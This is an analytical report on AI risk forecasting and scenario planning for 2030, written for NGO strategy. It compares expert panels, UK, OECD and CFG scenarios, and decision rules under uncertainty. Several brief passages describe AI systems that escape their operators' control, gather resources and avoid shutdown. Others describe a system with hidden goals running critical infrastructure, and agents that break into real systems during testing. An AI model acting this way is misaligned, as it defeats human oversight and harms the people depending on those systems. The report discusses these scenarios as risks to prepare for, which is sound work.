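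Some of this spread comes from overlapping categories, which split the vote among people with similar worries. But the experts' concerns also differed from their severity ratings. Competition tied for first on severity but was not among the five most common concerns. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns but twentieth on severity. A charity that supports isolated people might reasonably care more about that risk than its rating suggests, because the severity scale is based on mass deaths and billions of dollars. The ratings would be even less useful to an animal charity, because the scale has no column for harm to animals.

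#### The people most exposed are not the people most responsible

The experts agreed more about who would suffer. For nearly all 24 risks, their median rating for the vulnerability of AI users and the affected public was 4 or 5 out of 5. The affected public scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 or 5 for responsibility and typically 3 or 4 for vulnerability, since they face lawsuits, regulation and reputational damage but little of the direct harm. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 or 5 for responsibility. Companies that supply computing power and data scored only 2 for vulnerability on most risks.

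The same division exists in aviation and medicine, where passengers and patients are at risk and engineers and manufacturers are responsible for safety. Saeri and colleagues argue that law, liability and inspection give those industries a reason to protect the public, whereas the equivalent rules for AI are new or missing. An AI developer that slows down to make its product safer bears the whole burden but gets only a small part of the benefit. This is an argument for outside pressure on developers, which many campaigning NGOs try to provide.

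Not everyone accepted this division of responsibility. One expert compared AI to a knife, arguing that if courts blamed manufacturers for stabbings, manufacturers would make only blunt knives and criminals would use clubs. More evidence could settle who is most exposed, but it may not fully settle who ought to act, because that disagreement is partly about values.

### LEAP Wave 9: specific harms with dates

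The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, to forecast whether specific things would happen by given dates, rather than to rate broad categories. This was Wave 9 of the panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

The lower of the two figures comes from its question about an event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If one does happen, both experts and superforecasters put the chance that it comes by 2031 at 25%, and by 2035 at 50%. They most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They named transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often.

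The 15.5% chance by 2031 is 0.62 × 0.25, and multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives 17.5%. Such products are rough, as an example with three invented experts can show.

| | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2031 if it happens | Chance by 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Expert B | 62% | 60% | 37% |
| Expert C | 20% | 25% | 5% |

The medians of the first two columns are 62% and 25%, as in LEAP, but the median of the last column is 9%. If A and C swapped their answers in the middle column, the last column's median would be 22.5%. The true median for LEAP could therefore be above or below 15.5%, the product of 62% and 25%.

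#### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

LEAP's panellists also forecast the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period (more than 800 million people at today's population). They gave one forecast for slow AI progress to 2030 and another for rapid progress.

| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
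| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid ÷ slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

This increase is about twelvefold for 2030 and roughly fivefold for 2050 and 2100, although the institute summarises it as roughly fivefold. One likely reason the increase is smaller for the later dates is that the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. If progress is slow until then, AI could still catch up by 2050, which would bring the two risks closer together.

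The twelvefold figure is also more fragile, since it depends on a median of 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250. If that median were 0.2%, the increase would be fivefold here too. The absolute gap is smallest in 2030, at less than one percentage point, compared with four points in 2050 and eight in 2100. An NGO that quotes the twelvefold increase should also mention that the higher risk is 1 in 100.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about the effects of a smaller disaster. Some expected it to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

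The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe of this size from any cause. With rapid AI progress, the median expert put it at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of it to AI. With slow progress, the share due to AI was roughly 30%. Panellists who attributed a large share to AI thought it was becoming involved in every other route to catastrophe, such as war or disease. The share therefore depends partly on definition, because a pandemic that AI made slightly more likely could be attributed to AI or to disease.

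#### Cybercrime, democracy and government action

Panellists in Wave 9 also forecast cybercrime losses, which they expected to be about 50% higher in 2031 if AI progress was rapid than if it was slow. Those who expected high losses thought convincing fakes and automated targeting would favour attackers, because old computer systems and human trust are slow to change.

Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are authoritarian according to the Economist Intelligence Unit's index of democracy. Overall, the median expert and superforecaster expected the number to stay about the same until 2040. But the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that the number would reach at least four if AI progress is rapid, and a 5% chance that it would reach at least five. Reaching four would require two of the eight large democracies to become authoritarian. These forecasts refer to named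 countries and an independently published index, so human rights groups can use them more easily than the Delphi study's 18% for concentration of power.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected early action pointed to new EU powers due in August 2026 and to Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, which they took as evidence that AI already had dangerous capabilities. Others thought that voluntary restraint by companies would make government action less likely, or that governments would regulate how people use AI rather than its release.

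Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as a restricted release, because Anthropic had already released both models. An aid agency whose staff abroad depended on Fable 5 would still have lost access. The forecast of restricted releases therefore covers only part of the risk that matters to such an agency, which is losing a tool it uses.

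Wave 9 covered only harm, but rapid progress could also do a great deal of good. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, in the next wave, LEAP's median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. A global health charity would need to consider both sets of forecasts before deciding whether it wanted AI to slow down.

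### Why the two panels seem to disagree

The 21.5% and the 15.5% answer different questions.

| | Delphi study | LEAP Wave 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2025 to September 2030 | Mid-2026 to 2031 |
| Deaths needed | More than 1 million | At least 50 |
| Financial loss needed | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Harm to democracy, rights or privacy | Counts | Does not count |
| What has to reach the threshold | Harm from one kind of risk over five years | One event |
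| New measures against AI risks | None | Whatever panellists expect |
| Summary of the answers | Mean | Median |

The Delphi study's death threshold is 20,000 times as high as LEAP's, which should make its figure much lower. The financial threshold is the same, but it may be easier to reach in the Delphi study because experts could add up many small losses, as some clearly did. PPC Land quotes one who calculated that if AI put 200 graphic designers out of work for a year, their lost wages would exceed $1 million. If AI caused a twentieth of the roughly $500 billion that cybercrime may cost the world each year, the losses would reach $100 billion in four years without any single event that would qualify under LEAP's definition.

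The Delphi scale was also vague about what to compare the harm with. One expert asked whether it meant all the harm AI does or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI. The two readings give very different answers if a biased medical test causes deaths but the alternative is no test. Intangible harms are even vaguer, since people may disagree about whether a "global loss of privacy" has already happened.

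The Delphi figure is also higher because it assumes no new mitigations. LEAP's panellists could allow for new laws and better defences, and gave even odds that a major government would restrict a release by 2030. When the Delphi panel assumed pragmatic mitigations, its estimate for dangerous capabilities was 12%, below LEAP's 15.5%.

#### How much the average depends on a few pessimists

A few high answers can raise a mean a long way without moving the median. The width of the Delphi intervals suggests that this happened. For dangerous capabilities, the 95% interval extends about 4.75 points on either side of the mean. If all 120 experts who claimed knowledge of the subject answered, the spread of their individual answers was roughly:

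standard deviation ≈ (4.75 ÷ 1.96) × √120 ≈ 26.5 percentage points

No answer can be below zero, so a standard deviation larger than the mean implies that many answers were well below 21.5% and some were far above it. If seven experts in ten said 5% and the other three said 60%, the mean would be 21.5% and the standard deviation about 25 points, close to the estimate above, but the median would be only 5%. Other patterns of answers would fit too. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so an NGO that wants to rely on one of these figures could look up the median.

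The mean of the answers gives weight to the possibility that the pessimists are right, which matters when a mistake would do great harm. The median is closer to what a typical expert believes. But comparing one panel's mean with the other panel's median exaggerates their disagreement.

#### What remains

The choice of experts probably explains some of the rest. The Delphi panel were specialists in AI risk, some of them volunteers, who each rated the risks they had chosen to work on. LEAP's panel covers a wider range of fields. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may be more worried than others, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. In LEAP, though, the superforecasters thought the harm event slightly more likely than the experts did, so people from outside the field are not always less worried.

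Saeri and colleagues say that their panel's estimates agree with those on forecasting sites to within a factor of ten. This is a weak test, because any forecast above about 2% would count as agreeing with a panel estimate of 21.5%.

There is probably also real disagreement about the worst outcomes. The biosecurity experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at about 6% over four years, even with AI that gives expert laboratory advice. A million deaths should be less likely. Either most of the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks comes from financial and intangible harm, or the Delphi panel was considerably more pessimistic about mass deaths. Nobody can tell which without separate estimates for each kind of harm. Saeri and colleagues also found that their experts disagreed most about how likely a catastrophe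 was.

Experts disagree less about smaller disasters. A loss of $100 billion would count as a disaster of this kind under both panels' definitions, and neither panel considers such harm a remote possibility by about 2030.

### Why a conditional forecast does not show cause

LEAP's experts put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Each figure is the risk they would expect if they learned that progress had been that fast, and that news would also change their beliefs about other things. The forecasts therefore do not show that slowing AI down would remove four-fifths of the risk.

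Suppose, for example, that the risk depends only on whether the great powers are hostile to each other, not on how fast AI progresses. Suppose also that hostile powers race to build AI, so rapid progress is much more common when they are hostile.

| | Share of rapid-progress worlds | Share of slow-progress worlds | Risk of catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile powers | 90% | 10% | 11% |
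| Cooperative powers | 10% | 90% | 1% |

The conditional forecasts would then be:

- Rapid progress: 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10%
- Slow progress: 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%

These figures are exactly LEAP's. But a campaign that slowed AI without making the powers less hostile would leave the risk at 11%, so a peace organisation might achieve more.

The conditional forecasts could also err in the other direction and understate the danger of rapid progress. Governments may allow rapid progress mainly when AI has proved safe and slow it down after serious accidents, in which case rapid progress would be partly a sign of safety.

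Rapid AI progress probably adds some risk in itself because, as panellists plausibly argued, it leaves less time to adapt. The Forecasting Research Institute writes that its scenarios "partially identify" this additional risk. But the forecasts do not show how much of the eight-point difference slowing AI down would remove.

The Delphi study's two scenarios have a similar weakness. Governments that take sensible steps against AI risks are probably more competent in general, and might also handle a pandemic or a bank failure better. Some of the fall from 21.5% to 12% could reflect that competence rather than the steps themselves.

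An NGO that wants to know what its campaign would achieve should ask forecasters directly about the campaign's goal. It could ask how the risk would change if a court ordered a one-year pause in training the largest models and nothing else were different beforehand. The 2025 biosecurity study came closer to this by asking about named measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Forecasters can still answer such questions badly.

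### How little the evidence due by 2030 may settle

Estimates of the most extreme risks differ far more than the Delphi and LEAP figures do. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, and experts put it at 6% (80,000 Hours, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Saeri and colleagues cite about 3% for extinction caused by AI, which must be the experts' estimate, since the superforecasters gave only 1% to all causes together.

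The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at about 2.1%. Saeri and colleagues report that estimates for 2030 in such forecasting tournaments range from 0.01% to 0.35%. LEAP's estimate of 0.08% under slow progress is within that range, but its estimate of 1% under rapid progress is about three times the upper end.

The makeup of the two groups may explain some of the gap between experts and superforecasters. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The method used to elicit forecasts may matter even more. Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, warns that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so the figures could be too high or too low. When the organisers asked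 the general public about existential risk, the median answer was 5% with one wording and 1 in 15 million with another.

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out what would bring the two sides together. It organised an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify the reasons, with 22 AI experts and generalist forecasters (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Participants estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Those concerned about AI put it at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

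The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

This small change is less surprising than it looks, because a forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. For example, a concerned forecaster might put the risk at 20% and be 90% sure that a particular warning sign will appear by 2030. She would move to 21% if it appeared and to 11% if it did not, since 0.9 × 21% + 0.1 × 11% = 20%. The result she thinks most likely would move her one point further from the sceptics. A sceptic who doubts that the sign will appear also expects a result that supports their view, so each would change their mind substantially only after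 a result they consider unlikely.

The participants made their estimates in 2023, and some may have changed their minds. AI has since produced several results that most forecasters did not expect. But a board that postpones its decisions until events show who is right about existential risk may still be waiting when its 2030 strategy ends.

The two groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. The sceptics put the chance of AI severely harming humanity within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. This question covered more kinds of harm than existential catastrophe, so the figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, many of the sceptics seem to doubt that AI will cause a disaster this century more than they doubt that it ever could.

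## Scenarios for 2030 that carry no probabilities

Planners can also prepare for AI without forecasting it, by writing several scenarios and checking how a plan would work in each. This year the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and the UK Government Office for Science both published scenarios for 2030 without probabilities. An NGO can use them to find out how its plan might fail, but to decide how much to spend on preventing each failure, it also needs to estimate how likely that failure is.

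### How planners build a set of scenarios

The method is easiest to follow in GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios*. The office developed the scenarios in four stages in 2023, with advice from more than 70 experts, and published them in April 2025.

1. List the factors that matter most and are hardest to predict. GO-Science started with 27 and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI becomes, who controls access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate.
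2. Choose two extreme but plausible outcomes for each factor, such as tightly controlled or open access.
3. Combine the outcomes. Five factors with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team removed those that did not fit together, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and interesting.
4. Write a story for each combination, including the events that lead to it.

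Because the experts voted for a varied set of scenarios, the number of scenarios with a given feature does not indicate how likely that feature is. If two out of five scenarios include mass unemployment, that does not make mass unemployment 40% likely.

GO-Science also left new UK government action out of every scenario so that departments could test their own policies. It thought the government was unlikely to do nothing before 2030, and considered that assumption implausible. The scenarios therefore describe problems to prepare for, and an NGO would be wrong to quote one as an official prediction.

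### The OECD's four paths for AI capability

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, describes four paths that AI capability could take. It uses information up to October 2025 and interviews with nine specialists in computer science and robotics, and a larger expert group reviewed the results. It rates AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, with 5 meaning roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. If progress stalls, the scores stay there until 2030. If it accelerates, AI reaches 5 on the seven abilities that don't involve handling objects or guiding robots, and 4 on the other two.

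To make the paths concrete, they also extended METR's time horizon for software tasks at 50% success, starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes.

| Path | Assumption | Time horizon in mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Levels off at twice the 2025 figure | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft since 1960 |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics |
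| Progress Continues | Doubles every 7 months | 24 days | Computer chips under Moore's law |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | More than a month | Cost of DNA sequencing |

Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes, so each of these days contains 24 hours of work. "Two days" is 48 hours, more than a normal working week, and "24 days" is about 14 working weeks.

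The paper gives reasons for and against each path. AI progress could stall or slow because larger models had begun to bring smaller gains than developers hoped, and because training a model to reason might help only in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. But between 2012 and 2023, researchers halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, and some further advances of this kind are likely.

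Progress could continue at its recent pace because supplies of power, chips and data should allow a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's by 2030. But such a run might need 6 gigawatts of power, compared with the 20 or so that all data centres in the United States were using. AI may also remain poor at learning from experience. Acceleration depends partly on AI speeding up its own development, and trials of AI's help with programming had conflicting results. Developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company completed 26% more tasks with AI's help, but in a different trial AI slowed experienced programmers by about 20%.

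Hobbs and colleagues call all four paths plausible only in the sense that the evidence is too weak to rule any of them out. The experts did not treat the paths as equally likely. They expected something like Progress Slows or Progress Continues. Some also thought a stall was plausible, and some thought superintelligence was, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades.

The fastest path also assumes that each doubling comes 10% faster than the last, a figure the paper calls "relatively arbitrary". AI would reach the level described in Progress Accelerates in 2027 if the figure were 30%, in 2034 if it were 3%, and in 2037 if there were no speed-up.

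### The UK's five scenarios

The OECD paper says little about harm. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) covers both capability and its effects. It keeps the five uncertainties from 2023, with some changes, and adds job displacement as a sixth. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six. A high score is good on security but bad on job displacement.

| Scenario | Capability | Open access and competition | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
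|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios have equally capable AI but very different harms. In Slow Burn, AI share prices fall in 2028, hostile states use AI to persuade voters, and many young people come to depend on AI companions. In Open Frontier, anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best. Criminals run automated cyberattacks that last for weeks, and some AI systems escape their operators' control, gather resources and avoid shutdown.

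Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy differ just as much. In Augmented Growth, the economy booms and most people keep their jobs, though many can no longer do them when the AI fails. In Transformation Economy, British unemployment reaches recession levels, and only half of the people AI replaces find new work. Two American companies hold nearly all the market, and so much profit goes abroad that UK growth falls. An employment charity would need a different plan for each scenario, and a forecast of AI capability would not help it choose between them.

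In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. The leading system acquired hidden goals during training. It controls critical systems because its developers and the US government, racing against China, dismissed warnings.

In all five scenarios, criminals or hostile states misuse AI, employers replace some people who do routine office work, and the benefits go mainly to organisations and countries that adopt AI quickly. An NGO can reasonably prepare for these three problems first. But their presence in every scenario is weaker evidence than it seems, because GO-Science built some of the overlap into its scales. The security scale allows for some malicious use even at 5, and people use AI widely even when adoption is rated 1.

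Agreement between the OECD and UK sets is also weaker evidence than it seems. Hobbs was among the outside experts who advised GO-Science or reviewed its work, and some descriptions of AI in the two reports are very similar.

### A future missing from both sets

*The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), has five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios vary in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer or many lead it. In one ending, "silicon blackmail", a handful of companies control AI so completely that even governments cannot challenge them. The OECD and GO-Science leave this possibility out. In Transformation Economy, by contrast, the US government can still influence the two dominant companies. An NGO that plans to reduce AI risks by lobbying for regulation should test its strategy against "silicon blackmail", where it would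 probably fail.

### What the 2023 scenarios foresaw and missed

Nobody can fully grade a scenario for 2030 yet. A set of scenarios fails if something important happens that none of them covered, not just because most of its stories turn out wrong. The 2023 set covered possible developments well, but its timing was poor.

The scenarios include some turning points for 2025 that readers can now check. In the scenario AI "Wild West", authoritarian states begin to sell cheap, capable AI around the world. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model trained at a fraction of the usual cost, and China has since become the leader in models that anyone can download. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, a shortage of data centres pushes developers towards narrower systems. In reality, the largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and developers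 built general-purpose agents.

The 2023 set also included AI agents that would take over other people's data and computers to reach their goals. In these scenarios, open-source developers release the agents in the late 2020s, after the big companies have kept their own systems fairly safe. By the summer of 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had already broken into real systems during testing. A regulator that had watched only open-source developers would have missed these incidents.

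The error in timing is clearest in Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, one of the two scenarios with the highest capability score. In this scenario, a company announces an AI system as 2030 approaches that can work on the same task for several days or weeks. OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours in September 2026. They matched the fictional system's ability to work for days more than three years early, though they don't have its almost unlimited range.

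At the other extreme, in the AI Disappoints scenario, leading companies are only just moving beyond advanced text and image generators in 2030. GO-Science replaced this scenario with Slow Burn this year, explaining that AI was unlikely to disappoint conclusively. In 2023 it had deliberately left out any largely favourable future, but it has now added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture.

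### Scenarios that events have already overtaken

The OECD's Progress Stalls scenario was out of date when it was published in February 2026. It puts AI's time horizon at four hours in 2030, but GO-Science cites a METR estimate of 12 hours for that month. Even the lower end of METR's 95% interval was 5.3 hours.

Progress Slows may be the next scenario that AI models outpace. The best models can now finish software tasks that take a person about 40 hours, close to the 48 hours this scenario reaches in 2030. Getting from GPT-5's level to 40 hours took about 15 months, compared with about two years on the Progress Accelerates path. METR changed its tasks in November, so the comparison is rough. But even if the length of tasks that models can finish now grows only at its long-run rate, it will pass the 24 days in the Progress Continues scenario around the end of 2028.

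Hobbs and colleagues point out that AI progress might continue quickly until 2027 and then stop. An NGO that wants a slow scenario should therefore assume that AI stays at its late-2026 level, rather than returning to its 2025 level. CFG's slow scenario, Plateau, has the same problem as the OECD's, because progress in it has largely flattened by late 2026. Its ending is still useful. At the start of 2027, one company begins a last, enormous attempt to train a better model, and the result is known by mid-year. In one version the attempt fails and society has time to adapt, and in the other it succeeds and leads within months to a wave of automated hacking. An NGO that dropped its preparations after one slow year would be unprepared for the second version.

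GO-Science's Slow Burn and Open Frontier are harder to judge. In both, AI in 2030 can do technical tasks that take people days but is still limited at producing new insights. AI can already do such tasks, and in mathematics it has already passed that limit on new insights. Much of the rest of Slow Burn could still happen, because employers may restrict what AI is allowed to do, however capable it becomes.

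Parts of the extreme scenarios can also happen without the rest. In Take-Off, the US government decides who may use the best AI, and even close allies wait months for access. Three days before GO-Science published the scenario, the US government had cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. An aid agency should therefore not wait for superhuman AI before planning for the loss of its AI tools.

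Even the fastest UK scenarios may also be too slow. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, but none of the five GO-Science scenarios includes such a system before 2029. A department could test its plans against all five and still not have tested them against such an early arrival.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

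GO-Science says estimating likelihoods was outside the scope of its report, and that scenarios are for situations where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. Hobbs and colleagues found that their experts were too unsure for anyone to assign accurate likelihoods. If the experts have no good grounds for a probability, publishing one would present a guess as a finding.

Probabilities could also make readers plan worse. If an official report gave one scenario 40% and three others 20% each, many readers would prepare for the first, even though it would probably not happen. They might also ignore scenarios with very low probabilities. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did. A planner who had dropped every scenario below 5% would have been unprepared for it.

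Assigning probabilities to the scenarios is also technically difficult. Six uncertainties with five levels each have 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and GO-Science describes five of them. The probability that the world will match any one of the five exactly is close to zero. GO-Science expects the real future to mix elements of several, so the five probabilities would not add up to 100% in any useful way.

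But people can still give some scenarios more weight than others when no probabilities are stated. Britain's health department adapted GO-Science's scenarios to test its own strategy, and it used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This was a reasonable way to find out how the health service would cope with highly capable AI, but it treated such AI as a certainty and gave Slow Burn and Open Frontier no weight.

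Spending decisions also imply probabilities, even when a board doesn't discuss them. Suppose a charity can pay £20,000 for a measure that would save it £100,000, but only in a world like Transformation Economy. To get the best result on average, it should pay only if it thinks that world is more than 20% likely.

Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely, since more things have to happen. If each of Take-Off's six outcomes had an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all six would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Yet people tend to rate a detailed story as more likely than a simpler version of it, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Reading several contrasting stories probably helps, because no single one dominates, but readers still won't know how much to discount each one.

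"Plausible" also implies a rough probability without stating it. In 2023 GO-Science separately listed "wildcards" that it called possible but not likely by 2030, so it must have thought its main scenarios were more likely. This year even its lowest capability score means AI substantially better than today's, so it left out a complete stall, which the OECD included. Readers can't tell whether GO-Science thought a stall had a 1% chance or a 10% chance.

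Defenders of omitting probabilities can fairly reply that a rough judgement needs less evidence than a number. Ten experts might agree that Take-Off is likely enough to prepare for, even if their estimates ran from 5% to 50%. Such disagreement is a good reason to publish the range rather than omit probabilities, because a charity deciding whether to spend £20,000 would act differently at 5% than at 50%.

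Forecasters could combine the two methods by estimating the chances of a few broad features instead of whole stories. GO-Science groups its scenarios by whether AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most people at most of them, or outperforms experts at virtually all. With slightly tighter definitions, every future would belong to exactly one group, and a panel could give the three groups probabilities that add up to 100%. It could then estimate the chance of a particular harm within each group, much as LEAP's panel did for slow and rapid progress. If the middle group had a 45% chance, for example, and mass job losses had a 40% chance within it, the chance of both would be 18%. The stories would still help show what mass job losses might involve and what a charity could do about them.

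Forecasters can answer such questions when researchers ask directly. In the survey of economic effects by Karger and colleagues, the average economist gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance. It is less certain whether such figures are accurate enough to use, and they go out of date faster than the stories do. GO-Science took more than a year to publish its 2023 scenarios, while the AI Futures Project moved some of its dates by a year or more between August and November 2026. Anyone who attaches forecasts to scenarios should therefore date the forecasts and expect to replace them several times before 2030.

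## Rules for choosing a strategy when probabilities are disputed

A board that cannot agree on how likely each future is can still choose a strategy, because some decision rules need only rough probabilities and others need none. But every rule requires an estimate of how well each strategy would work, and an NGO can get that wrong as easily as it can misjudge the speed of AI progress.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

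In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and kept "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. A fire insurer faces risk because it can count how many of thousands of similar houses burn down each year. Someone starting a new kind of business faces uncertainty because they have no similar cases to count.

Knight thought that whether a probability was measured or estimated made no difference to a person facing a single decision. Someone who judges that a venture has a 25% chance of success will treat it much like a 25% chance calculated from records. Measurement helps an insurer because good and bad luck largely cancel out over thousands of policies. An NGO that chooses one strategy for four years cannot rely on luck cancelling out, however accurate its probabilities are.

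Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the research organisation RAND, describe a more serious difficulty. Under deep uncertainty, analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of these:

- how the main forces shaping the future affect one another
- how probable the different possibilities are
- how good or bad each outcome would be.

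Most forecasts of when AI will gain a capability involve what Knight called "uncertainty" rather than "risk". Forecasts of next year's test scores come closest to risk, since forecasters have made many similar predictions and scored them. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are much further from risk, and forecasters' medians differ by more than twenty years. Still, once forecasters agree on a definition of AGI, their disagreement is mostly about how fast AI will improve.

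Deep uncertainty better describes the larger harms. Experts disagree about how a capability would lead to a catastrophe, how likely each step is, and how to compare deaths with, say, the loss of democracy. Some smaller harms, such as online fraud, are closer to Knight's risk. Police forces and banks record enough fraud to estimate how often it happens, although AI may be changing the rate. An NGO can therefore use a probability distribution for the date a capability arrives with some confidence, but for a large new harm it needs to test its plan against a wide range of estimates.

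### Expected value: one choice, three sets of probabilities

Suppose an NGO must choose one of three strategies for the next four years:

- **A:** prepare for the early arrival of powerful AI.
- **B:** work only on harms that AI is already causing.
- **C:** split the budget between the two and keep a reserve.

According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), AI progress could plausibly stall, continue at its recent pace or accelerate before 2030. The invented payoffs below measure how much good each strategy would do, so 10 is twice as good as 5.

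| Strategy | Progress stalls | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The expected value of a strategy is its average payoff, with each future weighted by its probability:

expected value = P(stall) × payoff + P(continue) × payoff + P(accelerate) × payoff

Three board members, who agree on the payoffs but not on the probabilities, would each choose a different strategy.

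| Board member | Stall, continue, accelerate | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20%, 50%, 30% | 5.2 | 4.4 | 5.3 | C |
| Second | 20%, 40%, 40% | 5.8 | 4.0 | 5.4 | A |
| Third | 40%, 40%, 20% | 4.0 | 5.4 | 5.2 | B |

The obvious objection to expected value is that it needs the very numbers the board is arguing about. But the board may not need to settle them exactly. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. With these payoffs, C is the best choice when:

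0.6 × P(stall) < P(accelerate) < 0.6 × P(stall) + 20 percentage points

If the chance of a stall is 20%, C is best when the chance of acceleration is between 12% and 32%. Two people who put acceleration at 15% and 30% don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both would choose C. A board that agrees on a 20% chance of a stall and then chooses A is acting as if acceleration were more than 32% likely.

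The payoffs deserve as much attention as the probabilities. The first board member prefers C to A by only 0.1. If A would achieve 11 instead of 10 when progress accelerates, that member should switch to A, and few NGOs can predict their results that precisely.

#### Is a 1% chance enough?

Another reply is that an exact probability does not matter when the stakes are high enough. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there is at least a 1% chance of AI far beyond human ability within a decade, and that this is enough to justify urgent research and precautions because nobody can be confident humanity would survive.

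One reader of the essay objected that AI risk already gets plenty of attention and that researchers cannot usefully study the safety of a technology that does not exist yet. Another pointed out that a decade without superhuman AI would not show whether the chance of it had been 2% or 0.002%.

The 1% argument is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it isn't enough to decide how an NGO should spend its money. If the chance of a stall is 20% and the chance of acceleration is 1%, B has an expected value of 5.6, against 3.5 for A. If preparing for acceleration would do 1,000 units of good instead of 10, A would have the higher expected value, at 13.4. The choice therefore depends on how much the NGO itself could reduce the danger, which may be very little even if the danger is enormous. This is the most important number in the calculation, and the reader who doubted that research would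 help was disputing it.

### Two rules that need no probabilities

Maximin means choosing the strategy with the best worst case. The worst result is 1 for both A and B and 5 for C, so the NGO would choose C. The rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who set out a general theory of decisions in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950).

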